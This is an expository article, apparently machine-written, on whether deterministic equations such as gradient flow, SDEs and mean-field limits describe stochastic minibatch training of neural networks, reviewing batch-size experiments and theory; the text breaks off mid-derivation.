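# Whether deterministic analyses of neural network training capture stochastic training outcomes

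## How networks are trained and what the simplified equations leave out

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. In practice the search is noisy, because each of its thousands or millions of steps adjusts the weights slightly using only a few randomly chosen examples. Much of the mathematical theory of deep learning instead describes training with a smooth equation in which the starting weights determine everything that follows. Many theorems about what networks learn are about this equation, so their relevance to real networks depends on how well the equation matches what training produces. Researchers disagree about how well it does, partly because they mean different things by a match.

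### The training loop

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For n examples x_i with correct answers y_i it is the average

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ(x_i) is the network's output on one example, and ℓ scores how wrong that output is. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and points in the direction of steepest increase. Full-batch gradient descent steps the other way:

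θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η∇L(θ_k).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Each such step needs the whole dataset. Even for simple linear models it costs n times as much as a step on a single example, as Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, point out. Practitioners therefore use minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples:

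θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η(∇L(θ_k) + ξ_k).

Here ξ_k is the sampling error of the batch. It averages to zero, and its covariance is roughly Σ(θ)/B, where Σ(θ) measures how much the gradients of single examples differ from one another. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) sets out this standard approximation. Doubling the batch size B roughly halves the variance of the noise. The noise also changes as the weights θ are updated, because Σ depends on them.

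An epoch is one pass through the dataset. A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, so the "random" choices are the same in two runs with the same seed.

### Where the randomness comes from

Batch sampling is one of several sources of randomness in training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual ones: the random initial weights, the shuffling of the data, augmentation (random crops or flips that create more training examples from a small image collection), operations such as dropout that randomly switch off parts of the network, and low-level arithmetic on the hardware. Some tasks add other sources. For example, image generators that learn by flow matching, a method of turning noise into pictures, draw fresh Gaussian noise at every step, and *The FID Lottery* (2026) treats that noise as a separate source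 alongside initial weights and data order.

Experimenters can give each source of randomness its own seed. For instance, if they fix the augmentation seed and vary the data-order seed, the network sees the same altered images in a different order each run. Fixing all the seeds should make training produce the same network every time, and it did in the experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023).

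Hardware can make otherwise identical training runs differ. Computers store numbers to finite precision and round after nearly every operation, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the pieces may change from run to run. Summers and Dinneen measured a resulting difference of only 0.003% in the output of one operation, but such differences grow as training continues. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with everything else held constant gave identical predictions on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor their weights diverged within 100 steps.

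Setting a random seed does not control rounding. Engineers can force the sums into a fixed order, but this slows the computation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model of 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay any single step, bit for bit, even on a different kind of processor. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end.

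A training run that can be replayed exactly is still not deterministic in the theorist's sense, because its trajectory depends on a long list of batches, crops and rounding errors as well as on its starting weights. A deterministic analysis omits that list, so the starting weights (or the distribution they come from) determine the whole trajectory.

### Fresh data and repeated data

The meaning of L in these formulas depends on whether training reuses examples. In online training, the network sees each example only once, and L is the expected loss over the data distribution. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L, and training error and test error are the same. In multi-epoch training, the network passes over a finite dataset many times, and L is the average loss over that dataset. A large network can often drive this average close to zero in many different ways, some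 of which do much better on new data than others.

The noise also differs between shuffled and independently drawn batches. Shuffled batches cover every example exactly once per epoch, so their sampling errors would cancel by the end of the epoch if the weights stayed fixed. Most of the equations below assume independent draws, which don't guarantee this cancellation.

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) builds its study of SGD noise around this distinction and treats large language models as the main practical case of online training. But language models may not always be trained online. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while spending on pretraining compute grows fourfold. In its experiments with a 300-million-parameter model limited to 200 million tokens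 (word fragments), the best settings found used 16 passes over the data.

### Three descriptions of one run

Full-batch gradient descent is already a simplification of SGD. It keeps the finite steps and throws away the sampling noise.

Gradient flow throws away both. Let time advance by η at each step, so that t = kη, and shrink η towards zero. The jumps merge into a smooth curve that obeys

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

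Bach and Chizat note that SGD tends to the same curve under suitable conditions. The noise in its steps averages out as η shrinks. Each step adds noise with covariance η²Σ/B, and a unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the noise that builds up per unit of time has covariance ηΣ/B, which goes to zero with η.

For a small but nonzero η one can put that amount of noise back. The result is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

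dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^{1/2} dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the mathematician's model of continuous random jitter. The SDE retains the noise, in Gaussian form, and discards the finite steps. Learning rate and batch size enter only through their ratio, a point that *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) made early on. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review a large literature that treats this ratio as a temperature.

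The SDE does not reproduce any particular run, because the SDE and SGD use different random draws. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (Li, Tai and E, 2018) proves that the two have nearly the same distribution over a fixed stretch of time, in that the average of any reasonably smooth quantity differs between them by an amount that shrinks with η. Such proofs require a small enough learning rate, and *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) calls the required rate unrealistically small. At the rates people use, the SDE is therefore a heuristic that can break down.

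Researchers use continuous equations despite what they leave out, mostly because these equations are much easier to work with. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) note that gradient flow makes the theory of differential equations available but does not show how many steps training takes. They also bounded the gap between gradient flow and full-batch gradient descent, and found that it depends mainly on how the loss curves along the path. If the loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount, a single step size keeps the two within a chosen distance for as long as training runs. If some directions are flat, the permitted step shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the training time. If the loss curves downwards somewhere with strength m, the worst-case step shrinks in proportion to m/(e^{mT} − 1), because downward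 curvature drives neighbouring paths apart and early errors grow exponentially. With m = 1 and T = 10, this expression is about 1/22,000.

That is the worst case, and real networks seem to behave better. Elkabetz and Cohen proved that when common types of network are initialized near zero, the downward curvature along gradient flow is much milder than at arbitrary points. In their experiments on simple networks, reducing the step size often changed the trajectory only slightly. However, the bound has no term for sampling noise.

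Ankirchner and Perko (2024) state that gradient flow predicts averages over SGD runs with an error proportional to η, at any fixed training time. Individual runs deviate more from the flow. *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart* (2020) gives an error of order √η for a single run, and finds that the SDE improves on this only to the extent that the noise is close to Gaussian. For more general noise, the SDE may be no more accurate than gradient flow. All of these guarantees apply to a fixed training time as η shrinks, so they leave open what happens when η is fixed and training continues for a long time.

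### A worked example

The simplest numerical example of all this has a single weight θ and loss L = hθ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0 and has gradient hθ. The curvature h is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the weight starts at θ = 1.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh = 0.9, so after ten steps θ is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. Gradient flow decays as e^{−ht}. Ten steps of 0.1 make one unit of time, which gives e^{−1} ≈ 0.368, so gradient flow decays slightly more slowly than gradient descent.

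Now add noise of variance σ² = 1 to every gradient. (This is the noise after averaging over the batch, so a batch twice as large would make it one half.) The noise has mean zero and the update is linear, so the average over many SGD runs is exactly the gradient descent path, which Vyas and colleagues prove for quadratic losses in any number of dimensions. Single runs scatter around it. Every step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²σ², and the two effects balance when the variance reaches

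ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)) ≈ 0.053.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives this formula and its version for many weights. The SDE gives ησ²/(2h) = 0.050 instead.

| Description | Finite steps | Sampling noise | Mean after ten steps | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch SGD | yes | yes | 0.349 | 0.053 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | yes | no | 0.349 | 0 |
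| SDE | no | yes, as Gaussian noise | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| Gradient flow | no | no | 0.368 | 0 |

At this learning rate all four agree well about the mean, but not about the scatter. A variance of 0.053 is a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a run keeps moving around the minimum instead of settling there. Larger steps make the continuous descriptions much less accurate. At η = 1.5, gradient descent overshoots the minimum at every step, and the true variance is 3, while the SDE predicts 0.75.

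The example cannot show noise changing where training ends, because its loss has only one minimum. A random perturbation loses a tenth of its remaining effect at each step, so after fifty steps about half a percent of it is left. If the learning rate falls gradually to zero, every run ends at θ = 0, whatever batches it drew.

This changes when the loss has two valleys. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and +1 and a hilltop between them at zero. From a starting point of 0.05, just to the right of the hilltop, gradient flow and full-batch gradient descent both move to +1. But a typical noisy step at the same settings moves the weight by 0.1, which is enough to carry it over the top. About four runs in ten end up in the left-hand valley, according to a rough calculation that treats the hilltop as an upside-down parabola. The average over runs then lies between the valleys, where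 hardly any run ends up. Whether noise also sends SGD into different valleys when it trains real networks is an empirical question.

### Separate questions, and five views

A deterministic equation raises three separate questions: whether it predicts the typical path of a run, whether noise can change which solution a run reaches, and whether repeated runs of the same training recipe end in different places.

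Whether gradient flow predicts where a run ends is a separate question from whether all runs end in the same place. Noise might push every run towards the same solution, but one that gradient flow would have missed. Or the runs might reach different solutions only because they started from different weights, with gradient flow correctly predicting each one. The answers also depend heavily on whether "place" refers to a network's weights or its predictions, since two networks with quite different weights can make the same predictions.

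The literature contains five main views. The most favourable to the simple equations is that SGD ends up where gradient descent would have, with noise adding only some jitter and slowing it somewhat. Theorists of very wide networks reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They use the mean-field limit, which describes a network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, and in this limit the random differences between individual neurons average out. By contrast, a large body of work holds that noise determines which of several equal-loss solutions training reaches, because it moves the weights along the floor of a valley where gradient flow would stop. Others accept that step size and noise matter but think that equations with extra terms for both can account for them. Finally, some hold that training has several possible end states, each with its own probability, so a theory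 has to predict those probabilities rather than a single trajectory.

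## The view that noise only blurs a deterministic path

Vyas and colleagues directly tested the view that noise only slows training and adds jitter, which they named the golden path hypothesis. The golden path is the one that noiseless gradient descent would take, and the hypothesis holds that SGD takes noisy steps along it. If so, a larger batch mainly makes each step less noisy in exchange for more computation.

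The alternative view, called the "fork in the road", is that the amount of noise determines which region of the loss surface training explores, so runs with more noise learn different functions from runs with less, and either could have the lower loss.

Vyas and colleagues limit the hypothesis to natural settings in online learning, where every example is fresh. They accept that it fails for some constructed problems, such as one where noise lets SGD escape a sharp minimum, and that it generally fails when training reuses data. The hypothesis also concerns gradient descent with finite steps, so it could be true even if gradient flow misses important effects of step size.

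### The theorem for quadratic losses

Besides showing that SGD follows gradient descent on average when the loss is quadratic, Vyas and colleagues prove that noise never lowers the expected loss. Their loss is wᵀHw, where w is the vector of weights and the matrix H has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss never curves downwards. Each gradient carries independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, and the learning-rate schedule is fixed in advance. They write the update as

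w_{k+1} = (I − η_k H) w_k − η_k ξ_k.

Applying the update rule repeatedly expresses the current weights as the starting point multiplied by known matrices, plus each past noise multiplied by known matrices. The first term is the gradient descent path. In the expected loss, the products of noise with the starting point average to zero, and so do the products of noises from different steps. The expected loss is therefore the loss of gradient descent plus a term proportional to σ², so at every step a run with less noise has an expected loss no higher than that of a run with more noise.

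In the one-weight example of the previous section, the long-run variance of 0.053 adds about 0.026 to the average loss.

The proof assumes that the gradient is linear in the weights, so that equal pushes to the left and right cancel on average, and that the noise is equally strong everywhere. Neither assumption holds in a real network. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, measured how the noise varies in language models. They moved the initial weights a distance r in random directions and found that the variance of the gradient grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of r^a. The exponent a was about 1 for a model with 100 million parameters and 1.5 for one with a billion. This is evidence against constant noise, although the measurements followed random directions rather than a training path.

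The theorem also does not assume fresh data. It applies equally to a quadratic loss on a small dataset reused over many epochs, although the loss is then the training loss. So it cannot explain why online and multi-epoch training would differ, and the argument that they differ depends on experiments.

### Fresh data and repeated data

Vyas and colleagues trained three networks at several batch sizes, both with plentiful data and with a small subset that training repeated:

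- ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic collection of about five million small images. The repeated subset had 50,000 images.
- ConvNext-T, a more recent image classifier, on ImageNet. This collection is too small for true online training, so they imitated it with ten passes over randomly altered images. The subset was a tenth of the collection.
- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on C4, a large body of web text. The subset had about 100 million tokens.

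Only the ResNet used SGD, with momentum. The other two used variants of Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. The study's "SGD noise" is therefore minibatch noise in general.

With plentiful data, larger batches gave a lower test loss at every number of steps in all three settings. With repeated data, the curves at first matched the online ones, with larger batches again giving a lower loss. Later, the large-batch runs levelled off and the noisier, smaller-batch runs reached a lower test loss, so noise improved the final result of multi-epoch training.

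A small amount of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, lowered the online test loss on CIFAR-5m, even though a network that never sees an example twice has nothing to overfit. Some kinds of bias can therefore help with fresh data, so the finding that noise did not introduce a helpful bias in online training is not trivial.

The comparison is made at equal numbers of steps, where a run with a batch size of 512 has processed eight times as many examples as a run with a batch size of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples, larger batches did worse. Counting steps is reasonable here because the question is how noise affects a path made of steps. But the finding that noise only hurts does not show how best to use a fixed amount of data.

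Lower loss with less noise fits the golden path. It also fits a fork whose quiet branch happens to be the better one.

### Changing the batch size during a run

To test whether noise changes the path of training, Vyas and colleagues started one run with small batches and another with large ones, then switched the small-batch run to large batches partway through. If noise had put the small-batch run on a different and worse path, reducing the noise should not move it to the better one. If the run had followed the same path with added noise, its loss should soon match that of the large-batch run.

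In a GPT-2-small run, the batch size was raised from 64 to 512 sequences after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through, with the learning rate unchanged. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of the run that had used 512 throughout, shifted to the right. The shift means that the noisier run had covered less of the path in the same number of steps. Switching at other times gave the same pattern on C4. On CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without any shift.

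In the reverse switch, cutting the batch size made the loss jump and then follow the curve of a noisy run, again with a shift for GPT-2-small but not for the ResNet.

The shift makes the test less strict for GPT-2-small because loss curves late in training are smooth and fall slowly. Sliding one curve sideways until it meets another at a single point helps the rest of the curves match. Two networks can also have the same loss but make different mistakes.

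### Comparing predictions

For this reason Vyas and colleagues also compared what the networks predict. A classifier or language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|.

If one network gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 each, the distance between the networks' predictions is 0.2. Vyas and colleagues averaged this distance over test data and compared networks at equal loss.

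As a baseline, they measured the distance between two low-noise runs with different seeds. A noisy run was further than this from a low-noise run. But soon after they raised the noisy run's batch size (from 32 to 512 on CIFAR-5m, and from 64 to 512 on C4), the distance fell to almost exactly the baseline. On CIFAR-5m they repeated the test with runs that shared their initial weights, so that only the noise could make them differ, and got the same result.

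This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because a fork should have left a lasting extra distance between the runs. However, the test compares that distance with the distance between two low-noise runs, which is not zero. Suppose a recipe had two end states and runs at every batch size reached each of them half the time. A run that had switched to large batches would then be as far from a low-noise run, on average, as two low-noise runs are from each other, and the test would give the same result. The test therefore shows that the level of noise adds no detectable difference to those that already exist between runs, but it does not show that the runs agree.

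The low-noise runs still used minibatches of 512 or 1,024 examples. Exact gradient descent on fresh data would need the gradient averaged over the whole data distribution, which nobody can compute for real images or text, so the golden path is an extrapolation from large batches.

Vyas and colleagues concede that the naive version of the hypothesis fails for raw weights, partly because swapping neurons within a layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes. They think a more careful version might hold and leave it to future work.

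They also propose using gradient descent on the expected loss to study multi-epoch training, because the test loss in multi-epoch training follows the online curve for most of a run. This seems reasonable until the curves level off, but the differences between batch sizes appear after that.

### Later studies of language-model pretraining

The largest model in these 2024 experiments had 124 million parameters. Later studies of batch size have used models up to about fifty times larger, though they mostly hold the number of tokens fixed instead of the number of steps.

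In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the switching test on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a family of open language models. They started branches with larger batches from saved points in a run, trained each for 2 billion tokens, and checked whether the loss returned to within 0.01 of the loss in the smaller-batch branches. It did so up to a critical batch size, which was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents.

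They then trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 608 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion more in which the learning rate fell to zero.

| Batch size (documents) | Loss before the final decay | Loss after it | Loss on benchmark answers (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |
| Rising from 1,024 to 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |

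The large-batch run had lower loss before the decay and slightly higher loss after it, as one would expect if part of the small-batch run's excess loss was jitter, which disappears as the steps shrink. The final losses differ by less than 0.1%, although the large-batch run took a quarter as many steps. The gap on benchmark answers is larger, about 2%. It could be a real difference between the learned functions, but with one run per schedule it could also be ordinary variation between seeds.

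The rising schedule had the lowest loss of the three. Fazla and colleagues similarly found, in models of up to a billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens, that a batch size that grew during training gave a lower validation loss than either a small or a large fixed batch size. A noisy start apparently does no lasting harm to the loss, which fits the hypothesis well.

Other work supports the more general idea that loss curves are a predictable shape plus noise. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters, each for the length that makes the best use of its computing budget. After they subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss and divided each curve by its final value, the curves for different sizes lined up. When the learning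 rate decayed to zero, these scaled curves differed less between sizes than the unscaled curves of one size differed between random seeds. This held for up to the last half of training. A simple model of SGD noise accurately predicted the curves under several learning-rate schedules.

In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), the loss curves of plain SGD runs nearly coincided when the runs had the same ratio of batch size to learning rate, as the SDE would suggest. Muon, a newer optimizer that reshapes the update to each weight matrix, instead required the same ratio of batch size to the square of the learning rate.

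*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that plain SGD, which has a reputation for failing on language models, is competitive with Adam at GPT-2 scale if the batches are small and the momentum and clipping are well tuned. How much changing the batch size hurts training therefore depends on how the optimizer handles the noise.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found a clearer case in which training does not simply follow one path at different speeds. Partway through pretraining with Muon, they raised the batch size sixteenfold and, following a common rule, multiplied the learning rate by four. After the same number of tokens, the large-batch branch had fallen behind a small-batch control. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of roughly 85 million directions, those in which an approximate measure of the loss's curvature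 was largest. Over the next 8% of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

Their explanation uses a quadratic loss with noise, much like the one in the theorem. In that model, the best learning rate grows with about the square root of the batch size in directions where curvature is weak relative to noise, and almost in proportion to batch size where curvature is strong. No single learning rate suits every direction, so changing the batch size speeds up some parts of learning relative to others when runs are compared at equal token counts. Shifting a loss curve sideways therefore cannot fully describe the effect of batch size, although this does not show a fork, since the runs may still converge later.

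Nearly all of this evidence is about loss, but models with similar loss can differ in ways that matter. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the pretraining recipe with the lowest loss did not always give the best model after further training. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods made models forget less when they learned new material, even when they did not improve the pretraining loss. Those experiments did not isolate batch noise, so they don't refute the golden path, but they weaken any argument that runs with matching loss curves have produced equivalent models.

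### A case with an exact solution

For deep linear networks, researchers can write down the deterministic path and then add noise to it. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, f(x) = W_L⋯W_1x, with no nonlinear steps between them. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the weights multiply one another.

Suppose the correct answers come from a fixed matrix M, the teacher. Any matrix breaks down into modes, each of which takes one input direction, stretches it by a strength s and sends it to one output direction. Let w be the strength that the network has learned so far for one mode. In the simplest two-layer case w is a product ab, with one weight from each layer, and the mode contributes (s − ab)²/2 to the loss. Gradient flow gives

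da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

so dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w). If the layers start with a = b, they stay equal, and this becomes

dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

Growth is slow when w is small, fastest halfway, and slow again near s. The solution is the logistic curve

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^{−2st}),

where w₀ is the starting value. Setting w = s/2 gives the time to half-learning:

t = ln(s/w₀ − 1) / (2s).

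With w₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 2 is half learned at t = ln(199)/4 ≈ 1.32, and a mode of strength 1 at t = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one is at about 0.12. Smaller starting values widen the gap, and with w₀ = 0.000001 the two times are about 3.6 and 6.9. With such small starting values, the network learns in stages, and between them it stays for a while near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

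*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds minibatch noise using the SDE from the previous section, with fresh Gaussian inputs whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The paper assumes that the weights stay balanced and aligned, so that each mode has its own equation. Weights are balanced when neighbouring layers satisfy W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ, which generalizes a = b. They are aligned when the network never mixes the input direction of one teacher mode with the output direction of another.

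For two layers and batch size B, the variance that noise adds to w per unit of time is then

4(η/B)(2(s − w)² + σ_q²)w²,

where σ_q² is the variance of any random error in the labels. With clean labels this is zero at w = 0, largest at w = s/2, and zero again at w = s. The noise is strongest while the network is learning the mode and disappears once it has finished.

With clean labels, the distribution of w therefore shrinks to the single value s, where gradient flow also ends. With noisy labels, w keeps fluctuating around a value very close to s, with a variance of about (η/B)σ_q²s for two layers. For a learning rate η = 0.005, batch size B = 1, label noise variance σ_q² = 0.1 and s = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.02.

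In experiments with real SGD, the networks learned the modes in the same order as under gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but took longer to learn each one. The SDE predicted the order correctly but not the timing. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn every mode, while the simulated SDE took 30. The order stayed the same even though the assumptions held only partly. Networks with ordinary random initial weights did not start out balanced, and a few of the mixed terms that alignment rules out rose briefly while the network was learning a mode.

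Corlouer and colleagues treat the golden path as an open question that their results bear on, and this caution seems right. Noise could have changed the order of learning or trapped the network at a saddle, and it did neither. But it could not have led successful runs to different functions, because with unlimited fresh data M is the only linear map with the lowest expected loss. When a small dataset leaves many functions that fit equally well, noise can favour some of them, even in linear networks.

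### Matching SGD without random batches

The best-known attempt to train without noise on repeated data predates the golden path hypothesis. At the time, many researchers believed that minibatch noise was essential to good performance on new data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, looked for a counterexample by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, with the gradient of the whole dataset at every step.

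| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

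Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits how far the weights can move in one step. Clipping made full-batch training more stable, although some spikes in the loss remained.

These runs still altered the images at random. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, and SGD reached 90.07% after retuning.

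The obvious objection is that the gradient penalty may put the effect of noise back in. The penalty comes from earlier mathematical work on the implicit bias of SGD with finite steps. If the dataset is split into m equal batches with losses L_1, …, L_m, it changes the loss to

L(θ) + (η/4m) Σ_j ‖∇L_j(θ)‖².

The average of the squared batch gradients splits into two parts:

(1/m) Σ_j ‖∇L_j‖² = ‖∇L‖² + (1/m) Σ_j ‖∇L_j − ∇L‖².

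The last term is the variance of the minibatch gradients. The penalty therefore pushes the weights towards places where minibatch noise would be small, even though training uses no random batches.

The objection is therefore correct, and Geiping and colleagues largely share its premise, because they chose the penalty to reproduce this bias. They also checked whether the penalty was just a useful regularizer that would help any method. Adding it to SGD gave 95.81%, within the spread of the original result, as expected if SGD already had the bias.

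The objection matters less for the earlier improvements, longer training and clipping, which do not imitate noise and closed about 18 of the 20 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD. Most of the apparent benefit of noise was therefore due to poor optimization in full-batch training. The last two points still matter, since they are about 30% of the remaining errors and the higher learning rate did not recover them without the penalty.

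Some of the other runs suggest that the small size of the batches helps more than their randomness. SGD that used the same batches in the same order every epoch still reached 95.25%. Geiping and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to a side effect on batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs using batch statistics. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient gave 61% or 79%, depending on the kind of noise.

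When training repeats the same data, a deterministic procedure can match SGD's accuracy, but the one that did so used a modified loss. Plain gradient descent on the original loss was less accurate than SGD even after careful tuning. Because the match is only in accuracy, networks trained in the two ways may still classify individual images differently.

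## The view that very wide networks average the randomness away

The mean-field view treats a wide network much like a gas. The molecules of a gas move erratically, but its pressure is steady because pressure is an average over a huge number of them. In the simplest case, the network's output is likewise an average over its neurons.

### From single neurons to a distribution

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and the output

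f(x) = (1/N) Σ_i σ(x, w_i),

where w_i holds the weights of neuron i and σ(x, w_i) is that neuron's output on the input x. Suppose the loss on an example is (f(x) − y)²/2. An SGD step on that example, with learning rate α, changes w_i by

(α/N)(y − f(x)) ∇σ(x, w_i).

The factor 1/N appears because each neuron contributes only a small share of the output. The gradient ∇σ depends on neuron i alone, so the other neurons affect this step only through f(x), which is an average over all of them. A neuron's next update therefore depends only on its own weights, the example, and the distribution of weights across the network, regardless of which neuron has which weights.

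Each step moves a neuron a distance of order 1/N, so a noticeable move takes about N steps. If k counts steps, a suitable clock is t = k/N. In a short interval of t, the network goes through many examples while its weights hardly change, and the effects of the examples average out. The neuron then follows

dw/dt = v(w, μ_t) = α E[(y − f(x)) ∇σ(x, w)],

where μ_t is the distribution of weights at time t, f(x) is the average of σ(x, w) over μ_t, and the expectation runs over the data. When every neuron moves with this velocity, the distribution obeys

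∂μ_t/∂t = −∇·(μ_t v(w, μ_t)).

This is a continuity equation, meaning that the density of neurons at a point changes only because neurons move in or out. Several groups derived this mean-field limit for SGD in 2018.

The equation has no random term. The initial weights are still random, but the histogram of N independent draws approaches a fixed distribution μ_0 as N grows. Two networks with different seeds therefore start with nearly the same histogram, and their histograms follow nearly the same path, even though no neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other. The histogram also ignores the order of the neurons, which removes one difficulty the golden path study had in comparing raw weights.

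In the infinite-width limit, any fixed number of neurons that start out independent stay independent throughout training, even though they interact. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

The neural tangent kernel limit is also deterministic, but it divides the sum over neurons by √N instead of N. If each of the N neurons moves by about 1/√N, each changes the output by about 1/√N times 1/√N, and together they change it by an amount that does not shrink with N. In a very wide network the neurons therefore hardly move, and the network behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features. With the 1/N scaling, each neuron has to move a distance that does not shrink with N, so the features change. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) note in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that the frozen features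 of the kernel limit often make learning less efficient, which is a reason to prefer the mean-field limit as a model of real networks.

### Which step sizes remove the sampling noise

The derivation above used steps proportional to 1/N. De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, showed that the result depends heavily on this choice. Let η = γN^{β−1} be the step size applied to each neuron, including the factor 1/N, where γ is a constant that does not depend on the width N. The step is γ/N when β = 0 and γ at every width when β = 1.

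They compared a neuron in the finite network with a neuron that starts from the same weights and follows the limiting equation. For any β below 1 and a learning rate that stays constant during training, the expected value of the largest squared distance between the two, up to time T, is at most

C_T (1/(BN^{1−β}) + 1/N).

C_T depends on the training time but not on N or the batch size B. The first term comes from sampling noise and the second from having N random neurons instead of a full distribution. Since N^{β−1} is proportional to η, the first term is proportional to η/B, the same ratio that sets the strength of the noise in the SDE.

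With a batch size of 100, and leaving out the constant, the two terms are:

| Step per neuron | Sampling term, N = 10,000 | Sampling term, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ/N (β = 0) | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| γ/N^{1/2} (β = 0.5) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| γ/N^{1/4} (β = 0.75) | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Term from finite width, for any β | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

In the first row, the sampling noise is negligible compared with the effect of finite width, so a larger batch hardly helps. At β = 0.75, the sampling noise dominates. Doubling the batch size halves it, while halving it by widening the network would take 16 times as many neurons.

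At β = 1 the sampling term no longer shrinks with width, so the neurons approach a different limit, in which each follows an SDE. The squared distance from this random limit is at most C_T/N.

De Bortoli and colleagues looked for the two regimes on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a network of a million neurons that all started from the same weights. The weight they plotted ended at the same value in all seven runs at β = 0.75, but at different values at β = 1. On CIFAR-10, networks of three widths had test accuracies 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher at β = 1 than at β = 0.75. This weakly suggests that the noise that remains at β = 1 helps when training repeats its data, though the results have no error bars.

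The theorems apply only to a continuous-time model in which every neuron has its own independent noise, which averaging over many neurons cancels. In real SGD, all the neurons learn from the same batch, so an unusual batch affects them all at once, and averaging does not cancel the error they share.

A very simple network makes the difference clear. Let each neuron have one weight and let the input always be 1, so that the output is the mean weight m. The labels scatter around a value s with variance σ². A step on one example adds η(y − m) to every weight, so

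m → m + η(s − m + ε),
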